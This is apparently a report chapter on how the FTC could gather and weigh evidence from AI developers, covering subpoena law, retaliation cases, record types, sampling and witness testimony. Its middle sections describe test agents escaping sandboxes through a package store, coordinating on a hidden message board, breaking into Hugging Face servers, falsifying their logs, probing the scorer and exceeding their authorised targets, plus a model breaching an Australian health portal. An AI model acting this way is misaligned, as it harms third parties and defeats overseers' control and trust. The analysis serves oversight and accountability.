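A developer could object that its test methods, system instructions and training details are trade secrets. The FTC's rules let a recipient withhold material that is covered by a privilege, work-product protection or a statutory exemption, but federal law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets. Usually the company hands the material over and the agency keeps it confidential. A developer could also ask FTC staff to inspect its most sensitive files at its offices instead of taking copies. A nondisclosure agreement with an evaluator is also a poor reason to refuse, because a private contract cannot cancel a legal duty.

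In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court said that some burden is to be expected and that a company objecting to the cost of a demand must show that it threatens to seriously disrupt its business. Anthropic would struggle to show this, given its cash reserves and the speed of its July search.

FTC staff still have a reason to compromise, because the agency has to read what it receives. They often accept records in phases or a sample of a large collection. But random samples can easily miss rare incidents. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If investigators had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one incident. They would have needed to read about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance.

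Phased production suits this problem better. A developer could first hand over its records of outside connections, then the transcripts of the runs that made those connections, and finally the messages of the employees who dealt with those runs. A small random sample of the remaining transcripts could then show whether the connection records had missed anything common, though it would be little help in detecting rare failures.

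### Media Matters and the claim of retaliation

The objections described so far usually change what a company hands over or when. A First Amendment objection can stop a demand completely, as it did in a case brought by Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had shown companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded Media Matters' records. Federal courts blocked both demands as likely retaliation for the article. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order against Texas in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025).

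The FTC sent its own CID on 20 May 2025, as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. The 16-page demand listed 20 categories of material, including the group's editorial methods, its budgets, what it had received in its litigation with X, and its communications with other organisations that rate websites for misinformation. The FTC left out the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

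Media Matters sued in June, and the FTC denied its petition to quash in July. On 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued. She found that the group would probably prove the FTC had acted with "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, said it was "almost unheard of" for a court to block an agency's demand before the agency has tried to enforce it.

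In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel refused, two to one, the FTC's request to suspend the injunction against its demand. The main question was whether Media Matters could sue before the FTC went to court to enforce the demand. Since *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927), recipients have generally had to wait for the agency to do so. The majority made an exception because the demand was already doing harm. Other groups had stopped working with Media Matters, and its staff had held back from reporting on the FTC. If Media Matters had to wait, the agency could leave the demand in place indefinitely without a court ever reviewing it.

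To win its retaliation claim, Media Matters had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. At that stage, the FTC disputed only causation. The evidence of motive was unusually strong. Before he became chairman, Ferguson had urged the FTC to investigate because "progressives" fighting disinformation would not give up. He then hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters. The demand also followed two years of lawsuits and investigations over the same article.

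The judges stressed that their decision was preliminary and depended on a "presumably unique fact pattern". They said Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker dissented and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

The appeal ended before the court could rule on the injunction itself. Dreid (2026), in *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*, reported that the judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at a hearing on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC said that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues related to Media Matters. Media Matters (2026) announced on 4 May that the FTC had also promised never to send it a similar demand. The October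 2025 order remains useful to other recipients, but it is a prediction about who would win, not a final ruling.

### First Choice, the medical societies and NewsGuard

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge state subpoenas in federal court. The case, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, arose after New Jersey's attorney general demanded the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors to a religious group that counsels women against abortion. The state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026).

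The justices held unanimously that First Choice could sue before a state court ordered it to comply. The demand itself had injured the group because it would discourage people from giving (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. Their ruling would help OpenAI against the states only if the states had asked for something like a list of supporters, because records of chatbot tests do not reveal who belongs to a group or gives it money.

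A week later, Judge James Boasberg blocked FTC demands to two medical bodies that support gender-affirming care, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH). He found that both would probably prove retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). The Endocrine Society had argued that the FTC was targeting its scientific speech, especially its 2017 treatment guidelines, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission*. Boasberg relied on the *Media Matters* order, so the facts of that case were less unusual than the appeals judges had presumed.

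After WPATH's success, the FTC withdrew the demand and, together with several states, sued WPATH in Texas. In *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the FTC and the states asked the Texas judge to stop WPATH from using the Washington court to halt their lawsuit. If a developer blocked a CID, the FTC could likewise sue on the evidence it already had and request the same records in discovery.

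The American Academy of Pediatrics brought a similar case before a different judge. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Questions FTC's Motives in Third Transgender Probe Case* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 21 May, the judge questioned how the FTC's inquiry differed from the ones Boasberg had blocked. But according to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, the judge also wondered whether calling a demand retaliatory just because officials had issued a policy statement against such care would set a bad precedent.

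NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, has had less success. It received a CID on the same day as Media Matters and petitioned against it in January 2026, about eight months later, which suggests that staff had extended the 20-day deadline. Ferguson wrote the order denying the petition. NewsGuard then sued, quoting his public remarks about the FTC's "coercive power" as evidence of his motive (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC replied that the company had mischaracterised his remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

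Judge Dabney Friedrich refused an injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, one of its lawyers told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed. Her decision suggests that hostile remarks by the chairman are not enough to win an injunction if the recipient cannot show that the demand is harming it now.

### Whether an advocate of AI regulation could use these cases

Anthropic could argue that the FTC is punishing it for its views. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and the next month David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that favoured it. Ferguson later criticised how AI companies talk about their agents. When the FTC confirmed its demands for testimony, it named only Anthropic.

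This evidence is much weaker than the evidence in *Media Matters*. Sacks did not work at the FTC, and the reported part of Ferguson's speech dealt with who should pay for harm, not with what anyone should be allowed to say. OpenAI received a demand on the same day as Anthropic. Anthropic would also struggle to show that the investigation had silenced it, because the leaders of both companies publicly urged tighter rules on 30 November, more than six weeks after the CIDs.

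The government's best reply is that the break-ins gave it an obvious reason to investigate. The European Commission and the states suing OpenAI also raised the summer's incidents, so officials who did not object to Anthropic's politics thought the incidents worth pursuing too. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can defeat a retaliation claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the protected speech.

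Government lawyers could also cite *Isbrandtsen-Moller v. United States* (1937), in which a shipping company objected to an order for its records. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an order with a lawful purpose does not become illegal because the official had another motive. The case did not involve retaliation for speech, so it would not answer a strong First Amendment claim. But the government could add that if criticism from officials were enough to block a demand, a company could protect itself from investigation by taking a public position that the administration disliked.

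The reply works best for requests about incidents and marketing. It would be much weaker if the FTC asked for drafts of an executive's essay on AI regulation, or for a company's messages to lawmakers and campaign groups. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California protected a political campaign's internal messages because the other side had not shown a sufficient need for them. A developer could use that reasoning to object to a few requests while answering the rest. FTC staff would lose little evidence about safety practice, unless the messages showed that executives privately doubted their public claims.

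METR might have a stronger case than either developer, depending on what the FTC asked for. It publishes findings on a matter of public concern, as Media Matters does, and it depends on other organisations' willingness to work with it. If the FTC demanded its donor list, editorial discussions and messages to other safety groups, METR could cite *First Choice* and *Media Matters*. It would need sworn statements from staff or partners describing the harm, since NewsGuard lost for lack of such evidence. METR would find it much harder to present a request for its test records on a single break-in as punishment for its views.

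## Reading internal records, with the Hugging Face incident as the example

When a company hands over its records, FTC staff have to decide what each one proves. After a safety incident, they need to know what happened, what the company knew at the time and why the model acted as it did. They can seldom learn all three from a single record. A server log may show when an agent reached another company's computers, but not whether any manager had heard about it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful example because OpenAI, outside investigators and Hugging Face each published an account, and the accounts disagree in places.

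### What each type of record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | What staff meant to test, and with which safeguards | Staff may not have followed it |
| Raw test results | What the company had measured by a given date | They cover only what staff chose to test |
| Drafts of a system card | Which findings the company added, softened or removed | A deletion may have corrected an error |
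| Launch approval | Who let a model or test go ahead, and on what evidence | The form may leave out the real discussion |
| Incident ticket | When staff opened a case, what they concluded and who closed it | Early conclusions are often wrong |
| Monitoring alert | The earliest time the company could have known | Perhaps nobody read it |
| Staff messages | Who knew, who objected and who overruled them | People joke, use shorthand and settle things by phone |
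| Agent transcript | What the agent did, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote | It can have gaps or false entries, and the reasoning may not be the real cause |

Transcripts and raw results are usually the best evidence of what happened, but tickets, approvals and messages are better evidence of what people at the company knew.

A deletion from a draft can have more than one explanation. Suppose the first draft of a system card reported that a model had escaped its test environment twice, and the published card reported no escapes. The company may have hidden them, or an engineer may have checked the logs and found that both were false alarms. The comments beside the deletion and the logs from that week would show which happened.

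Alerts are easy to misjudge in hindsight. If a monitoring tool raised 500 similar alerts in a month and 499 were harmless, the engineer who dismissed the other one made an ordinary mistake. If the tool raised only three, dismissing one looks much worse. FTC staff therefore need records of every similar alert and what the company did about each.

Staff messages can reveal disagreements that don't appear in any published document. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta documents through discovery in a lawsuit over children's safety, and they became public in January 2026. Reuters reported that Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic AI companions for minors. In one exchange, employees wrote that they had pushed for parental controls and that leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The messages are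 good evidence that staff had raised the risk, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because the employees were describing his decision secondhand.

### OpenAI's account of the break-in

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes how agents used Artifactory to get out.

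| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in Artifactory | No reported reaction |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
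| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the system offline |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and built a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories | No reported detection |
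| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents; it linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

The table leaves open what OpenAI's leaders knew. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders had connected the activity to a message board. Yet OpenAI wrote that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. These statements can both be true if nobody passed on the June findings, which would be a failure of communication. It would be more serious if a leader had read the findings and still approved the restart, because that leader would have taken a known risk.

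OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and Axios led with that point in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI did not name the team that saw the agents in May or the people that team told.

OpenAI also said it had not caught the agents sooner because its existing monitors, which read models' chains of thought, did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be right, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors for the review using what it had learned from the incident. If the current system had the same tuning, it was set up to detect behaviour its designers already knew about. To test the claim, an investigator would want the monitor's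 version history and its rate of false alarms, since staff soon ignore a monitor that alerts them constantly.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Outsiders began asking for more detail within days of OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for more openness. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of how the agents had behaved.

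Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms:

- Time: six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, though the original plan was for two days.
- Dates: OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July.
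- Questions: the parties agreed on seven. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the other, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.
- Money: METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.
- Access: the investigators could ask for data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
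- Publication: apart from the general scope and terms, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The private report had more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

The data improved between visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can help reconstruct an attack but can't show how common the behaviour was, because it leaves out agents that saw the message board and did nothing wrong. After the investigators pointed out the data's limits, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

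The investigators also checked for important gaps by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. FTC staff could use the same check on the records a developer produces, because it compares two sets of records that the company's systems created separately.

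Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but few held back for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

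About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsification. A company's server logs are normally reliable because the people under investigation did not write them, whereas these agents were trying to change the record of what they did.

### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs or been describing attempts during training, or one of the findings may be wrong. An FTC lawyer could settle this by asking for every stored copy of the log for a few of the affected runs and comparing them.

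The two reports also differ on the agents' aims. OpenAI's technical report stressed that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had the right flag but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had got it by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for that.

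To estimate how common each aim was, the investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not check these labels closely and noted that the motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's shorter post also described the agents' worry about the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

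Hugging Face's records offer a separate check on what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee who worked on the company's technical review said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored. OpenAI and Hugging Face also confirmed the link between their cases by comparing evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced some of the logins that OpenAI staff found in the agents' files after the attack. This match is stronger confirmation than agreement between OpenAI and METR, because METR's transcripts came from OpenAI.

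The transcripts also provide evidence against FTC chairman Ferguson's claim that AI agents in such incidents were carrying out instructions, at least as far as OpenAI's instructions in this case go. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw against its target. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack on the target but not on Hugging Face.

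The agents did, however, receive instructions from one another. A few coordinating agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and one OpenAI researcher suggested that training the models to collaborate might explain why those agents complied. OpenAI had chosen to run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. That choice supports Ferguson's separate view that developers should be liable for the harm.

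### The case against the terms, and METR's defence

An obvious objection to the investigation is that OpenAI controlled too much of it. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the sightings in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not examine whether managers had responded properly to the warnings, which is the part most likely to embarrass the company.

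OpenAI's control over publication also means that readers have to trust METR's judgement about whether the missing material matters. OpenAI removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, as well as some figures, to protect its intellectual property. METR states in its redaction summary that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

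Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They said these concerns had affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also pointed out that OpenAI had been forthcoming, had invited them back twice and had supplied more data when asked.

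The defence is fairly persuasive on the questions METR answered. The report includes many details OpenAI would not have chosen to advertise, such as the falsified transcripts and the agents' knowledge that they were out of bounds. It also came out seven weeks before the FTC sent its CIDs, so at that point the public had learned more from a voluntary arrangement than from any regulator. But the defence doesn't resolve the gaps in scope, because an investigator can't reach an honest conclusion about records it never saw.

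### What a legal demand could add

A CID could reach the period before 26 June and the decisions that METR agreed not to examine. For the Hugging Face incident, the most useful records would be:

- messages from the internal team that saw the agents in late May, and any replies
- the ticket for the alert of 27 June, including the reasons for letting the test continue
- the approval to restart testing on 7 July, with whatever the approver had read
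- transcripts and security logs from 13 to 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network
- OpenAI's copy of METR's private report, along with its requests for changes to the public version
- papers that went to the board committee overseeing the review

The old message board may also survive. OpenAI told the investigators that replacing Artifactory on 6 July had erased the messages on it, and they saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI's report says staff preserved the old system's storage when they took it offline the day before. If that storage still exists, it may contain weeks of messages that METR never read. Those messages could show how much responders would have learned by reading them in early July.

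A demand would also require OpenAI to give its assurances under oath. Its staff told METR that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July, but METR could not punish a false answer.

OpenAI might withhold some of this material by claiming legal privilege. It could make that claim for work by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and other experts, because it hired them to assist its lawyers. The claim would be harder to make for the June ticket or the May messages, which predate any legal dispute.

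For a consumer protection case, the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol matters more than the research model that led the attack, because customers pay to use Sol. OpenAI answers that customers get a version with more safeguards. It reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual setup. The FTC would need the raw results to judge how reassuring that is. If half of the unprotected runs had compromised infrastructure, a hundredfold fall would still leave one run in 200. The FTC would also need to know how many runs OpenAI tested and whether it made the comparison before the incident or, as its account indicates, only afterwards.

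### How many transcripts to read

Investigators can't read every transcript, so they may take a random sample. If a fraction *p* of runs contains misconduct, the chance that a sample of *n* runs includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one run in 1,000 contains misconduct, a sample of 300 runs has only about a 26% chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 3,000.

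Misconduct can therefore be present even when a sample shows none. If investigators read 300 runs and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one run in 100, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the sample size.

Small samples work well for common behaviour. To save time, Wijk and colleagues ran some of their searches on only 10 to 30 transcripts, including a search for whether agents knew they were doing something unintended. That was enough to show that agents often knew. But if a search of 30 transcripts had found nothing, the behaviour could still have occurred in nearly one in ten transcripts across the whole set. The investigators later searched the whole set for rare conduct such as deceiving humans.

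The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every case. If the reader catches only 70%, an investigator needs about 4,300 runs for the same 95% chance. The AI model that searched for falsified transcripts missed at least one agent's tampering, so the true share was probably above 7%.

Which runs an investigator samples from can matter more than how many they read. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If the total was 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up 4% of them, and about 75 random transcripts would probably have included one. But OpenAI later reviewed millions of runs from its training and testing. Among three million runs, the same 1,200 agents would be one in 2,500, and an investigator would need to read about 7,500 transcripts for the same chance of finding one. FTC staff should also choose the sample themselves, because a company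 that picks it can favor weeks when little went wrong without altering any records.

### Gaps that remain after full production

Even if OpenAI gave the FTC everything it had, the record of the incident would be incomplete. Most of the transcripts METR received were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had reset and wiped recent entries. Some transcripts stopped early. Agents also exchanged files through outside services that the message board's records did not cover.

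The board's records may not be intact either. By the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have altered the copied records in any important way, because the attempts they saw had failed. But they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

There was also too much text for the investigators to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading at a normal pace would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

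Those AI analysts made mistakes that people did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had tried to slip harmful code into Hugging Face's software under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's Frontier Risk Report had described similar unreliability in May.

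GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was analysing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. FTC staff would probably have to use AI for the same work, and could reduce the risk of being misled by using models from several developers. They could also mix in transcripts containing known misconduct to measure how much each model missed.

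Records are weakest on why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI found that one of the training runs that produced the research model had increasingly rewarded it for probing its surroundings. It also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. This suggests that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But agents with hard tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so investigators can't separate the two causes from these figures alone.

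Researchers could run an experiment in which they give the same model solvable and impossible tasks with equal time limits, or tell some agents that they are free to give up, and compare how often each group looks for a way out. METR could not do this because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The FTC could use a CID to obtain the results of any experiments OpenAI had already run, including unflattering ones, but not to order new tests.

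The FTC could prove that a safety claim was false without knowing why the model misbehaved. But the agency would need a better explanation of the misbehavior to judge whether OpenAI's fixes were likely to work, or to write a settlement requiring different ones. Staff could at least ask OpenAI to preserve the research model, because nobody could run the experiment if the company deleted it.

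## Taking testimony from executives and staff

An approval form can show that a manager let a test restart after an incident, but it may not show what she had read or who had disagreed. FTC staff can ask her under oath at an investigational hearing, a private session for questioning witnesses. Her answers are useful only to the extent that she knows what happened, remembers it and tells the truth.

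### How an investigational hearing works

A CID for testimony gives the date, time and place of the hearing and names the FTC official who will run it. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the hearing normally takes place in a federal court district where the witness lives or does business, so many OpenAI and Anthropic employees could testify in or near San Francisco. The FTC must tell anyone under investigation what the inquiry is about, but under the Code of Federal Regulations it can do this by providing a copy of the commissioners' resolution. If the resolution is broad, it gives a witness little idea of the questions to come.

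The witness takes an oath or affirms, and a stenographer records the session. The official must exclude everyone except the witness, the witness's lawyer, FTC staff and whoever is recording, unless the official and the witness agree to admit someone else. Without such agreement, Anthropic's lawyers could attend an engineer's hearing only if they represented the engineer. Companies often offer employees this representation, and it is usually convenient. But if the engineer would have to testify that her manager ignored her warning, she needs a lawyer of her own.

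The witness's lawyer can advise the witness in private about any question. A stricter FTC rule bans most such advice while a question is pending, but it covers hearings under section 9 of the FTC Act, which the agency does not use in consumer protection cases. Objections must be brief and not hint at an answer. The witness must still answer after an objection, unless the answer would reveal privileged material or incriminate the witness.

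The FTC's rules set no maximum length for testimony, whereas federal court rules normally limit a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) to one day of seven hours. When the questions end, the witness can ask to clarify an answer, and the official ordinarily agrees. The witness can later read the transcript and request changes, even ones that reverse an answer, but must give reasons. The official marks each change on the record.

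### Questioning a named person or the company

The FTC can demand testimony from a named person, as it did with Anthropic's executives in October, or from the company itself. A named person answers from personal knowledge and can truthfully say "I don't know". When the FTC demands testimony from a company, it lists the subjects, and the company must choose one or more people to testify about them. Their answers bind the company, and they must give any information it knows or can reasonably find out, so they have to read the records and ask colleagues beforehand.

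FTC staff could ask OpenAI's representative, for example, when anyone at the company first saw agents using the message board in Artifactory. A representative who had no part in those events would still have to find out. But the representative will have prepared with the company's lawyers and cannot say what a particular manager was thinking. Staff would do better to ask the representative about dates, systems and policies, and the managers about their own decisions.

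The FTC can make people testify to its own staff, but not before Congress. A congressional committee has to call its own witnesses, with a subpoena if necessary. CBS News incorrectly reported that the FTC could compel Anthropic and OpenAI to testify before Congress.

### What witnesses disclosed in Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him five days later. The public statement gave no examples, but witnesses gave several under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

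Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak, so a request for stored email might have missed it. He also said that most of his supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had believed some of her claims without checking them with the people involved.

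In video testimony at the trial, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She said she sent the model to the board to be safe. When asked, she said Altman had not told her the truth.

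Her testimony is good evidence that two executives gave her conflicting accounts of whether a safety review was required. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood the lawyers. An examiner would need to ask Altman and Kwon separately what they said to each other, and look for any written advice. Altman told the jury that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

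Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed it. She did not think the release itself was very dangerous, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the directors had lacked confidence in the information they received from Altman. This was a serious problem because their job was to oversee the business on behalf of a nonprofit.

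These witnesses had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever had both left to start rival AI companies, and Musk, who owns another, chose much of the testimony the jury heard. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati or the board.

### What OpenAI conceded in Australia

On 6 October 2026 Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions in Sydney from an Australian parliamentary committee on AI. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) says the committee had called him to appear. News reports do not say that it used any legal power to compel him.

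The committee wanted to know about the breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. During internal testing, OpenAI had asked a model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Infobae reported that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the portal, where it ran commands, viewed internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

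The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon told the committee that this response was "not good enough", and made several more specific concessions:

- OpenAI should have told the affected agencies sooner, even with partial information. It had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.
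- The breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age reported him as agreeing.
- Staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, when they should have gone directly to ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.
- Altman had not known of the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others at OpenAI had. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reported this exchange.

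The last answer would be the most useful to an investigator because it shows that people at OpenAI knew of the breach while their chief executive was meeting a senior member of the affected government. An FTC examiner would ask who those people were, who had prepared Altman for the meeting and whether anyone had decided not to tell him. In the answers that news outlets reported, Kwon spoke of "people" and "the process" and did not name anyone.

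Kwon also spoke for Altman about what Altman knew. Altman had declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to summon someone in California. Before the hearing, Kwon read a statement to journalists and took no questions. The reports mention no closed session or withheld document, so it was mainly Altman's own account and the names of the staff involved that stayed out of public view.

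OpenAI had reasons to be contrite. It was waiting for Australia to approve a large data centre whose computing power it planned to buy, and the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. In those circumstances, apologising for a slow email conceded fairly little. Kwon's admission that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed is more persuasive because it supported the case for mandatory reporting, although he said OpenAI would welcome such a requirement.

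### What witnesses explain poorly

A witness may speak confidently about something only a colleague saw. Sutskever did this when he relied on Murati, and an executive would do the same by describing a test from a slide presentation. FTC staff can use such testimony to find the person who was there, but they should not treat it as proof of what happened.

Anthropic's evidence in Sydney shows how little a denial may cover. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and "we have looked". KBC reported that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, far more than the 141,006 runs in its July search. But Orr also said the company had "much less visibility" into what had happened for its customers, because businesses typically have stricter rules on deleting data, according to The Standard's *Anthropic tells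 Australia it's open to laws requiring reporting*. His denial is therefore stronger for Anthropic's own tests than for its customers' agents. A CID could require the company to say how many customer runs it had been able to check.

Records settle technical details better than testimony does. If a safety lead remembers that a test server had no route to the internet but the firewall log shows one, the log is probably right. The regulator's staff can still ask why she believed otherwise, since her answer may reveal that she relied on a mistaken diagram or a colleague's assurance.

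Witnesses are least reliable on why a model misbehaved. An engineer who watched an agent break into a server can describe what the agent did and what it was told to do, but can only offer a theory about why it did it. Under oath, the engineer must honestly believe that theory, but it may still be wrong. The examiner should ask what other explanations the team considered and whether anyone tested them.

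### Whom to call, and in what order

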